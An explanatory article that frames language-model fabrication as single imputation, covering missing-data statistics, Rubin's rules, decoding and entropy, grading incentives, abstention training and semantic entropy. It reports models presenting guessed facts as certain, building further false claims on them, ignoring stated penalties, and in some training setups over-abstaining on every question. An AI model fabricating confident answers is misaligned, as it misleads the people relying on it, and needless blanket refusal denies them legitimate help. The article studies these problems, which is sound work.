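# Fabricated answers as single imputation, and how to represent what a language model filled in

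## How are gaps in data filled, and how does a language model produce an answer?

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. When a question calls for a fact that the model's training did not supply, the model often still gives a specific, plausible answer, such as a date of birth or an article title, in the same wording it would use for a true one. A *fabrication* is a specific statement that a model presents as fact without having the information to support it. Many authors write "hallucination" or "confabulation" instead, but they define those words in conflicting ways.

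Statisticians have dealt for decades with a similar practice called *imputation*, which replaces a missing value with a substitute. When a survey respondent leaves a question blank, for example, an analyst can fill in a plausible number. In *single imputation*, the analyst fills each blank once and then analyses the data as if respondents had supplied every value, which makes the results look more certain than they are. *Multiple imputation*, a remedy available since the late 1970s, fills each blank several times with random values and uses the disagreement among the results to measure how much uncertainty the missing data add. Some methods for judging a language model's answers are superficially similar. They ask the model the same question many times and measure how much the answers differ. Whether the statistical theory supports those methods depends on the details of both procedures.

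### Gaps in data

Missing data are values that an investigator meant to record but does not have. *The problem of missing data*, the opening section of Stef van Buuren's textbook on imputation, begins with the mean of 1, 2 and 4, which is 2.33. If the last number is missing, the statistical language R returns NA ("not available") instead of a mean. An analyst can tell R to skip the missing entry, but R then returns 1.5, which is the mean of only 1 and 2.

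The textbook's running example is a record of air quality over 153 days in 1973, with no ozone reading on 37 of them. A regression that predicts ozone from wind speed can therefore use only 116 days. If the analyst adds solar radiation, which also has gaps, the software drops 42 days, so two models meant to be compared are fitted to different samples. Dropping incomplete records can discard much of the data. King and colleagues, cited later in the chapter in *Ad-hoc solutions*, estimated that in political science more than half of all records were incomplete on average.

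Published tables rarely show any of this. Of 510 data sets in a well-known collection by Hand and colleagues, only 13 contained a code for missing values. One of the others lists the decathlon scores of 34 athletes at the 1988 Olympics. It has no gaps because somebody left out the five other athletes, who did not finish.

The *estimand* is the quantity the analyst wants to know, such as the mean income of a whole population; a sample yields only an estimate of it. The *standard error* measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to the next. For the mean of n independent values, it equals s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a single value from the mean. The square of the standard error is a variance, and statisticians use both. An interval that extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate should contain the estimand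 in 95 out of 100 samples. The interval's coverage is the share of samples in which it actually does.

### Filling each gap once

According to the textbook's *Historic overview*, the word "imputation" first appears in its statistical sense in the US Census Bureau's work in 1957, but the practice of filling gaps is older. The overview includes a European world map of 1459 whose makers filled unexplored regions with invented continents.

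Suppose 30 of 100 measurements are missing for reasons unrelated to their values. (Gaps that depend on the missing value itself are harder to handle.) The 70 observed values have a standard deviation of 10. An analyst who uses only these 70 gets a standard error of 10/√70, or about 1.20, for the mean, which correctly reflects the uncertainty from having 70 values.

Suppose the analyst now fills all 30 gaps with the mean of the 70. The mean stays the same, but the standard deviation falls from 10 to 8.35, because the new values add nothing to the sum of squared deviations, which stays at 69 × 100 = 6,900, while the divisor rises from 69 to 99. The software then divides by √100 instead of √70 and reports a standard error of 0.835, which is smaller than the 1.00 that 100 real measurements would have given. The resulting 95% interval extends 1.64 to either side of the mean. That is only 1.37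 times the standard error based on the 70 real measurements, so the interval contains the estimand about 83% of the time instead of the nominal 95%.

In the ozone record, mean imputation likewise lowers the standard deviation from 33 to 28.7, as the same arithmetic predicts. The correlation between ozone and solar radiation drops from 0.35 to 0.30, because the filled-in days all have the same ozone level regardless of solar radiation.

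Better guesses still distort the data. The analyst can predict each missing ozone value from that day's solar radiation and fill in the prediction, which is the most likely value under the model. Each guess is then better on its own, but together the guesses lie on a perfectly straight line, unlike real ozone readings, and the correlation between ozone and solar radiation rises to 0.39. *Ad-hoc solutions* calls this method "probably the most dangerous" of those it describes, because the result looks like careful work but makes the variables seem more strongly related than they are.

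To make the spread more realistic, an analyst using stochastic regression imputation adds random noise to each prediction, matching the noise to how far real readings fall from the regression line. The filled-in values then scatter as real ones do, and the correlation is preserved, although some analysts dislike altering the best available guess. The standard error is still too small. In the example of the 100 measurements, filling each gap with a random draw restores the standard deviation to about 10, and the software reports a standard error of 10/√100 = 1.00, as if all 100 values were real. The actual variance of the estimate is 1.73, of which 1.43 comes from having 70 real values and 0.30 from the random draws, so the standard error should be 1.31. Knottnerus (2022), in *On Kalman Filtering, Parameter Uncertainty and Variances after Single and Multiple Imputation*, a discussion paper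 from Statistics Netherlands, calculates that a nominal 95% interval covers the true value 86.4% of the time when 70% of the values are present and 78.5% of the time when half are, in line with figures that Donald Rubin and Nathaniel Schenker published in 1986.

*A gentle introduction to imputation of missing values* (Donders, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2006) uses a small simulation to explain the problem to medical researchers. As long as the observed data account for which values are missing, single and multiple imputation both give unbiased estimates of the associations under study, but the standard errors are correct only with multiple imputation and are too small with single imputation. For surveys, *Statistical Standards*, the rulebook of the US education statistics agency NCES, cites a range from Kovar and Whitridge. Standard formulas understate the variance by 2 to 10% when 5%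 of answers are missing, and by as much as 10 to 50% when 30% are. In the example of the 100 measurements, mean imputation gives a variance of 0.70 when it should be 1.43, an understatement of about half, which is at the top of that range.

### Filling each gap several times

Multiple imputation grew out of a problem Fritz Scheuren encountered in 1977 while working on a joint project of the US Social Security Administration and the Census Bureau. A national survey was missing answers about income, and the Bureau filled each gap with another respondent's answer. Scheuren saw that nobody could properly calculate the variance of the results, so he asked Rubin what to do. According to *Historic overview*, Rubin replied that imputing one value could not be correct in general, because even an analyst with a good model of how missing incomes relate to observed answers cannot calculate a missing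 income with certainty. He proposed creating several versions of the data, perhaps five, and studying how they varied. Drawing values at random instead of estimating the best value was a drastic break with earlier practice.

*Multiple imputation in a nutshell* describes the procedure in three steps. First, the analyst makes m completed copies of the data. The observed entries are the same in every copy, but the filled-in entries differ because each is a fresh random draw from the *imputation model*, a probability distribution for the missing values given the observed ones. Second, the analyst runs the same ordinary analysis on each copy, which gives m results that differ slightly, only because the filled-in values differ. Third, the analyst pools the m results into a single estimate with a single standard error.

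The less a filled-in value varies across the copies, the more firmly the data support it. If a respondent in a disability survey reports being able to walk but skips the question about getting up from a chair, the analyst can draw "yes" with a probability of, say, 0.99, and nearly every copy will contain "yes". If a growth study is missing someone's height and records only that she is a woman, the draws will vary widely. In the ozone record, days 25 to 27 were cold and windy, which narrows the range of plausible ozone levels, so the imputed values for those days are low and close together.

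For the pooling step Rubin supplied formulas that statisticians call Rubin's rules. Each copy l yields an estimate Qₗ and a squared standard error Uₗ, and the pooled estimate Q is the plain average of the Qₗ. The variance has two parts:

- the within variance U, the average of the Uₗ, which is the uncertainty that would exist even without gaps, because the data are only a sample;
- the between variance B = Σ(Qₗ − Q)²/(m − 1), the variance of the estimates from copy to copy, which is the extra uncertainty due to the missing values.

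The total variance is

T = U + (1 + 1/m)B.

The term B/m is there because an average over a finite number of copies is itself slightly off. The share of the total that comes from missing data is

λ = (1 + 1/m)B / T.

*Why and when multiple imputation works* applies the rules to nhanes, a small set of US health-survey records with gaps, using ten imputations. The pooled estimate of the slope of body-mass index on age is −2.13. The within variance is 0.906 and the between variance is 0.238, so the total variance is T = 0.906 + 1.1 × 0.238 = 1.17 and λ = 0.262/1.17 = 0.224. A little over a fifth of the uncertainty about the slope therefore comes from the missing values. With the within variance alone, the slope is 2.24 standard errors from zero, past the threshold of 2.07 for significance at the 5% level. With the total variance, it is 1.97 standard errors from zero and no longer significant.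 The threshold also rises to 2.13, because the gaps leave less information.

λ would be 0 if the analyst could re-create the missing data perfectly and 1 if the missing data caused all the variation. When it exceeds 0.5, the imputation model has more influence on the final result than the model that the analyst set out to fit.

In the example of the 100 measurements, each completed copy has 100 values with a standard deviation near 10, so U = 1.00. Knottnerus's formula for this situation gives B = 0.43, provided that the draws also allow for the uncertainty in a mean estimated from 70 values (a condition of what Rubin called proper imputation). With very many copies, T comes to 1.43 and λ to 0.30, the share of values missing. The square root of T is 1.20, the same standard error that the 70 real values give on their own. In a case this simple, multiple imputation adds no information to those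 70 values. It can improve on discarding incomplete cases when other variables help to predict the missing values. In the regression of ozone on wind, temperature and solar radiation, twenty imputations give a standard error of 0.628 for the wind coefficient, compared with 0.654 when the analyst discards the incomplete days.

None of this works with one imputation, because the formula for B divides by m − 1 and becomes zero divided by zero when m = 1. A single estimate has no spread to measure. The completed data set can't be used to estimate B either, because a filled-in 57 looks exactly like a measured 57. Ordinary software in effect sets B to zero.

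Knottnerus calls statements that single imputation systematically underestimates the variance "incorrect and misleading", and blames the usual variance formula, which assumes n real observations. An analyst who knows that 30 of 100 values are imputed can calculate B from U without a second round of imputation, as 1.00 × 30/70, which is again 0.43. With a variance formula that fits the method, one random draw per gap gives intervals with the full 95% coverage. The intervals for the 100 measurements compare as follows.

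| Treatment of the 30 gaps | Variance from | Half-width of nominal 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the observed values | customary formula | 1.6 | 83% |
| One random draw per gap | customary formula | 2.0 | 86% |
| One random draw per gap | corrected formula | 2.6 | 95% |
| Two random draws per gap | Rubin's rules | 3.1 | about 95% |
| Ten random draws per gap | Rubin's rules | 2.4 | about 95% |
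| Very many random draws per gap | Rubin's rules | 2.3 | 95% |

A single draw with the right variance formula even gives a narrower interval than two draws with Rubin's rules, because two estimates are too few to measure their spread well and the method widens the interval to compensate. Analysts traditionally used 3 to 10 draws, and the textbook now suggests about 50. Knottnerus is right about the arithmetic, so the defensible criticism of single imputation is only that treating filled-in values as observed causes harm. Correcting for this requires a record of how many values were filled in and a variance formula derived for that particular way of filling them. Multiple imputation doesn't need the special formula, because the spread of the results supplies the missing term.

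### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is also a probability distribution, over text. Given any sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program starts with an initial sequence, chooses a next token according to the model, appends it, and repeats with the longer sequence (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024, *Text Generation*, lecture notes). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and the answer's earlier tokens.

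A decoding rule chooses each token of the answer using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same question should give the same answer every time. Random decoding draws the next token in proportion to the probabilities, so the answer can change from one run to the next. *Repeated sampling* means asking the same model the same question several times under random decoding.

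A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The model first computes a raw score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature sampling divides all the scores by the temperature before that conversion, as the tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery explains. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. As the temperature approaches zero, random decoding becomes greedy decoding.

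Suppose a language model is asked where a minor Tuscan painter was born and, for simplicity, that each town is a single token. At temperature 1, the model gives Siena a probability of 0.60, Pisa 0.30 and Lucca 0.10. The probabilities become 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05 at temperature 0.7, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. Under greedy decoding, the answer is always Siena. What the model has learned is the same in all four cases.

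Users of the newest systems often cannot set the temperature. Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the documentation of a web-programming framework, reports that the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject requests that set it. Gemini silently ignores the setting, and so does DeepSeek while it is reasoning. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, from a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, likewise lists the sampling parameters as removed on Claude Sonnet 5. Users can still ask such a model the same question fifty times, but the developer has decided how much the answers vary.

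Developers also change the distribution itself. A *base model* has gone through only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Post-training*, which is all the training after that stage, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs over others. A post-trained model's probabilities are therefore no longer simply a forecast of how text tends to continue.

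### Entropy, calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

Sampled answers are usually words, and words have no variance. *Entropy* measures their spread instead. If pₖ is the share of answer k, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, measures the entropy of ten answers to each question, drawn at temperature 0.7. With natural logarithms, ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, an even split between two answers gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.30. For the painter's birthplace, the model's own probabilities have an entropy of 0.90 at temperature 1 and 0.76 at temperature 0.7. Under greedy decoding, the answers have an entropy of 0, however spread out the model's probabilities are.

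*Calibration* is agreement between the probabilities given to statements and how often those statements are true. If a forecaster gives many statements a 70% probability, about 70% of them should turn out true. A 95% interval that covers the estimand 83% of the time is badly calibrated. A language model's calibration seems to depend partly on its stage of training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares base and post-trained versions of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Post-training could disrupt this calibration, and so could letting a base model reason before answering, which made it underconfident. Most assistants in daily use have undergone post-training and many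 reason first, so the good result for base models may not apply to them.

Uncertainty comes in two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty reflects real variability, or the existence of several valid answers, and more knowledge does not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. The uncertainty about the missing ozone readings is epistemic, because the air had one definite ozone concentration on each of the 37 days, but nobody has the reading. The uncertainty about the painter's birthplace is also epistemic. Entropy does not distinguish the two kinds. If somebody asks the model to name any town in Tuscany, and it again gives Siena 0.60, Pisa 0.30 and Lucca 0.10, the entropy is still 0.90, although all three answers are correct.

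## In what sense is a fabricated answer a single imputation?

Suppose a museum asks a language model for a short report on a minor Tuscan painter. The museum's files contain a 1480 contract for the painter's first large altarpiece but no birth record, and the model did not learn the birth year in training. The model still writes that the painter was born in 1460, won the commission at only 20 and must have been a prodigy.

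The missing value is the birth year. The imputation model is the language model's probability distribution over possible years, given the prompt. The museum receives one value from that distribution, and nothing in the report distinguishes 1460, which the model filled in, from 1480, which comes from a document. Suppose, for simplicity, that each year is a single token, and that the distribution is as follows.

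| Birth year | Probability | Age in 1480 |
|---|---|---|
| 1460 | 0.30 | 20 |
| 1455 | 0.20 | 25 |
| 1450 | 0.20 | 30 |
| 1445 | 0.15 | 35 |
| 1440 | 0.15 | 40 |

Under greedy decoding, the model writes 1460 every time, just as regression imputation fills an ozone gap with the most likely reading. A museum that asks again may mistake the repetition for confirmation. Under random decoding, the model writes 1460 in 30% of reports and 1440 in 15%, which corresponds to stochastic regression imputation with a single draw. Either way, a single report gives one year and doesn't show the spread of the model's distribution, which has a mean age of 28 and a standard deviation of 7.1 years.

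The decoding rule matters more when somebody collects many answers. Suppose the museum wants the average age of 100 such painters at their first commission, and the table gives the correct probabilities for each painter independently. Greedy and random decoding produce lists that look equally exact. Greedy decoding makes every painter 20, so the average is about eight years too low. Random decoding gives an average close to 28, typically about one year from the true average of the 100.

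*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of random draws. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Someone who asked only once would have received one precise date, with no sign that asking again would produce a different one.

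In 2026, van Buuren knew of no earlier work that explicitly connected multiple imputation with the uncertainty of language models. Van Buuren also pointed out that a statistician's imputations are an intermediate step in an analysis, whereas a language model's answer is the product that the user sees. Another difference is that a statistician knows which cells were empty. Nobody records which parts of the painter's report were filled in, so nobody can apply the kind of variance correction that Knottnerus proposes for single imputation.

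### What later sentences do with the filled-in year

The rest of the painter's report follows from the birth year. The subtraction is correct, and 20 would be young for a large altarpiece, so a reader who checks only the reasoning will find no mistake. The model treats a year it has just filled in like a year from the contract, just as statistical software treats a filled-in ozone reading like a measured one.

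Several experiments suggest that language models build on their own errors. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, devised questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered incorrectly. The models then supported their wrong answers with further false claims. When the researchers presented those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models therefore produced most of the false claims because the claims fit an answer already in the text, not because the models lacked knowledge.

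Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often one fabrication follows another in long answers from Qwen3 models, using Claude with web search to check each claim. In the 8-billion-parameter model, about 29% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported. After an unsupported claim, the risk was 1.71 times as high, or about 50%. In the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), the ratio was only 1.08, but most of its claims were unsupported anyway. Some of this clustering could arise because obscure details tend to appear next to each other. The ratio stayed above 1 in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, so the difficulty of the whole topic is a less likely explanation, though difficult passages within an answer could still contribute.

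Chakrabarti also found that the models' uncertainty faded quickly after a fabrication. The entropy of the next-token distribution rose sharply at the first unsupported claim and halved in less than one token, while disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of resampled answers varies, was 28 to 34% lower for fabrications that followed another fabrication than for the first in a run. Similarly, in the painter's report, the model may be very uncertain about the birth year, but once 1460 is in the text, it would have little uncertainty about the painter being 20.

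To apply multiple imputation, the museum would draw the birth year several times and have the model finish a separate report from each draw. Draws of 1460, 1450, 1440, 1455 and 1460 give ages of 20, 30, 40, 25 and 20, and perhaps only the two reports with an age of 20 would mention a prodigy. If the museum instead kept "born in 1460" and resampled only the text after it, all five reports would probably mention a prodigy.

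### Does a single question have a variance to understate?

A statistician might object that single imputation is a problem in analyzing data sets because it makes standard errors too small, and that the answer to one question has no standard error. The painter was born in one particular year, so the model's answer is either right or wrong.

But people use answers, and single imputation understates the reader's uncertainty about whatever the reader builds on one. In the museum's case that includes the painter's age, and Rubin's rules apply to the age directly. Each completed report gives an exact age, because subtracting one year from another adds no uncertainty, so the within variance U is 0. With very many reports the between variance B is 50.7, the square of 7.1 years. The total variance is therefore also 50.7, and λ, the share due to missing data, is 1. The museum's single report implies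 a variance of 0. For a conclusion that is either true or false, a probability takes the place of the variance. If only a 20-year-old would count as a prodigy, the model's own distribution gives that conclusion a 30% chance of being true, while the report presents it as certain. (The figures describe the museum's uncertainty correctly only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated.)

The objection is stronger when nothing further depends on the answer. A quiz contestant who must name the painter's birth year should give the most likely year, 1460, however the probability is spread over the other years. That answer has a 30% chance of being right, while a random draw from the table would be right only 21.5% of the time, the sum of the squared probabilities.

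The quiz criterion selects the wrong method when applied to imputation, as van Buuren's textbook shows in *Imputation is not prediction*. The simulation there deletes some values from complete data, fills the gaps and measures how far the filled-in values lie from the deleted ones. Over 1,000 runs, the root mean square error is 0.725 for regression imputation and 1.025 for stochastic regression imputation. The criterion therefore favours regression imputation, even though that method gives a biased slope and confidence intervals that are too short.

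The larger error is 1.41 times the smaller, which is the square root of 2. The true value scatters around the prediction, and a properly noisy draw scatters around it by the same amount, so the average squared distance between the true value and the draw is twice that between the true value and the prediction. An imputer who wants the filled-in data to vary as much as real data has to accept the larger error.

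### Why training leads a model to guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model will make errors even if its training text contains none. They compare generating statements with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. In their test of this task, half of the statements are valid and half are errors drawn evenly from all plausible errors. Any language model can take the test. It accepts a statement if its own probability for that statement is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If c is the share of statements that the model misjudges in this way, the probability that it generates an error satisfies

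error rate ≥ 2c − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements. The term δ measures miscalibration: it is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

The factor of 2 arises because an error that the model wrongly accepts makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice as often. A model can also wrongly reject valid statements. If it is calibrated, its total probability of generating a rejected statement still equals the frequency of rejected statements in the training text. Valid statements account for at most V/E of that total, because each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/E, so the rest must go to errors.

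The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as it is for a birthday the model has learned nothing about. The model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half of the test wrong. Since δ is 0, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model generates a wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

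To estimate how many facts are like this, Kalai and colleagues extended a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024). That result uses a method, dating back to Alan Turing, that takes the share of observations appearing exactly once in a sample as an estimate of the total probability of everything the sample missed. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The 2025 theorem also allows for prompts and for "I don't know" as an answer, and it subtracts correction terms that, with 100 million training examples, lower the bound from 20% to about 18%.

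The bound applies only to arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. It doesn't cover arithmetic, and it gives no reason to expect fabricated article titles, since most titles appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models are poor at storing titles. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate* points out that fabrication isn't inevitable, since a model can abstain when uncertain. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise writes "I don't know" never fabricates, although it would be useless as a model of ordinary text.

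Calibration is desirable for imputation. When nobody knows a birthday, a statistician wants an imputation model that spreads probability over the dates according to their plausibility, and training a base model encourages this. A program fabricates an answer when it draws one date from that distribution and presents it as fact.

### Why grading rewards the guess

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of filling the gap. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit. Like the closeness contest in van Buuren's simulation, such grading measures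 only how well a single value matches the truth.

They propose a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has a probability q of being correct can expect to score

q − L(1 − q)

by answering. This is positive only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants answers only above a confidence of t therefore sets that fraction equal to t, which gives L = t/(1 − t). The expected score from answering is then

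(q − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive when q is above t and negative when it is below.

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 for 0.75, an error corrected in the 2026 version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.) For the painter, the answer 1460 has an expected score of 0.30 under ordinary grading, −0.40 at a threshold of 0.5 and −6 at a threshold of 0.9. Human exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust to it. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses an unannounced penalty of 4 to grade commercial products that answer questions from a collection of documents, so answering has a positive expected score only above 80% confidence.

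### Newer tests of the grading argument

Grading by accuracy alone can hide how often a model answers wrongly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini was more accurate, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, its average score is −0.56 and GPT-5-mini's is −0.05. When told always to give its best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly. Only about 9% of its extra guesses were right, so it had mostly declined questions it could not answer.

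If grading is the problem, a model should abstain more when the question states a high penalty for wrong answers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, using ten models and penalties from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, answering has a better expected score than abstaining only above 99% confidence, yet the models still answered almost everything. Their stated confidence was still somewhat informative. When the researchers applied the threshold to it themselves, the average score of all ten models improved on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark.

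In the *Nature* experiment, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. Differences in the questions and instructions may explain the different results. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may respond better.

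Changing the reward during training has a larger effect. Many reinforcement-learning methods sample several answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. As *TruthRL* (2025) explains, if a fabrication and "I don't know" both receive −1, training favours neither, whereas a reward of 0 for "I don't know" makes training favour it over a fabrication. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an expression of uncertainty the same reward as a correct answer. After this training, Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained before, abstained on 55.2% of the questions in the PopQA benchmark, while overall accuracy fell by less than 15% of its earlier level.

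In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward for "I don't know" cut a Qwen model's wrong answers on multiple-choice medical questions from 32.5% to 10.3%. The same approach failed on open-ended questions because the model wrote "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it. These experiments show that rewards can change how often a model guesses, but not how much of today's fabrication comes from developers' pursuit of benchmark scores.

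Rewards can also make a model abstain too often. In the same medical test, a smaller Granite model trained with the same reward ended up abstaining on every question. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" with fixed rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that the penalty rule can cause this under certain conditions. If answering everything loses points on average, training lowers the model's general tendency to answer, including on questions it can answer correctly. Once answers become rare, the model has little to learn from and keeps abstaining. Che and colleagues therefore recommend training the model to always answer and report a confidence, scoring that confidence for accuracy, and applying the threshold only when the model is in use. The reported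 confidence also keeps information about uncertainty that a bare "I don't know" discards.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to follow whatever threshold the user states. They traced the failure of earlier attempts to the common step of dividing each question's rewards by their standard deviation. If half of the sampled answers are right and half are wrong, the division turns the rewards into +1 and −1 whether the penalty was 1 or 9, so the threshold has no effect on training. After they removed the division and kept the largest penalties under control, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and on 49% at 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still well short of the requested 90%.

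The *Nature* experiment also included a remedy that needs no training. The model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced correct answers. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so the check looks harmful under ordinary grading. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the same check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28, so even one additional draw helped indicate which answers were guesses.

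## What do self-consistency and semantic entropy take from repeated samples?

In the *Nature* experiment, a second answer to each question helped show which answers were guesses. Two widely used methods draw more samples, often ten or more. *Self-consistency* returns the most frequent answer, and *semantic entropy* measures how much the answers differ in meaning.

Suppose somebody asks a language model ten times for the birth year of a little-known sculptor. The model answers 1931 five times, 1933 three times and 1929 twice.

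### Voting on the answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, wanted better answers to arithmetic and common-sense questions. The usual approach was to put a few worked examples in the prompt, so that the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and to decode greedily. This produced a single line of reasoning, in which one mistake could make the answer wrong. One question asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled answers used different reasoning, and both gave the correct distance, 25 miles.

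Self-consistency has three steps:

1. The model produces m outputs under random decoding. Each consists of a reasoning path rᵢ and a final answer aᵢ.
2. A program extracts the final answers, for example by taking the first number after "The answer is", and discards the reasoning.
3. The program returns the answer with the most votes,

 argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

 where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if the i-th answer is a and 0 otherwise.

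For the sculptor, 1931 wins the vote with a share of 0.5. The vote adds up all the paths that end in the same answer, so an answer can win even if the single most probable path leads to a different one.

If the token probabilities are available, the program can weight the votes. An output with K tokens t₁, …, t_K gets the weight

w = exp[(1/K) Σₖ log P(tₖ | question, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)],

which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and the answer with the largest total weight wins. Wang and colleagues compared several schemes using PaLM and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 40 samples per question. Greedy decoding solved 56.5% of the problems, the plain vote 74.4% and the weighted vote 74.1%. Weighting made little difference because the weights were nearly equal.

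Two other schemes did much worse. Without the factor 1/K, the weight is the probability of the entire output, and accuracy was 59.9%. That probability shrinks quickly with length, so a few outputs can dominate the total. Scoring each answer by its average weight per vote ignores how often the answer came up, and accuracy was only 22.1%, so the useful information was mostly in the frequencies.

Wang and colleagues also found that vote share correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using a low share as a sign of uncertainty. Only this second use resembles multiple imputation, since it treats disagreement among the samples as information.

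### Grouping answers by meaning

A vote needs answers that a program can match exactly. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy for free-text answers, where the same answer can be worded in many ways. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy of the three wordings is 0.94. Combining the first two, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

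A program finds such groups by checking whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question. It compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model trained to recognise implication. They checked it against 300 answers labelled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on one data set and 95.5% on another. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 for the same task.

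Requiring implication in both directions can be too strict. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital television service, a Llama 2 model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The date implies the year, but the year does not imply the date, so the program formed two groups and the entropy wrongly suggested a fabrication. (Longer answers that make several claims are harder still to group.)

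With token probabilities, the probability of a meaning c, given the question x, is the sum over all wordings s that express it:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), for s in c.

The semantic entropy is then

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x), over all meanings c.

Because nobody can list every meaning the model might produce, Farquhar and colleagues use only the sampled groups and divide each group's probability by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Like the weighted vote, their method uses geometric means of token probabilities so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.

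The 2023 method instead took an unweighted average of −log P(c | x) over the groups, so a rare meaning counted as much as a common one. Kuhn and colleagues describe this estimator as unbiased, but if the sculptor's three years had probabilities of exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it would give 1.17 instead of the true entropy of 1.03.

Without token probabilities, the program uses the share of samples in each group. If nᵢ of the M answers fall in group i, the *discrete* semantic entropy is

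−Σᵢ (nᵢ/M) log(nᵢ/M).

For the sculptor, this gives 1.03 nats, the unit of entropy under natural logarithms.

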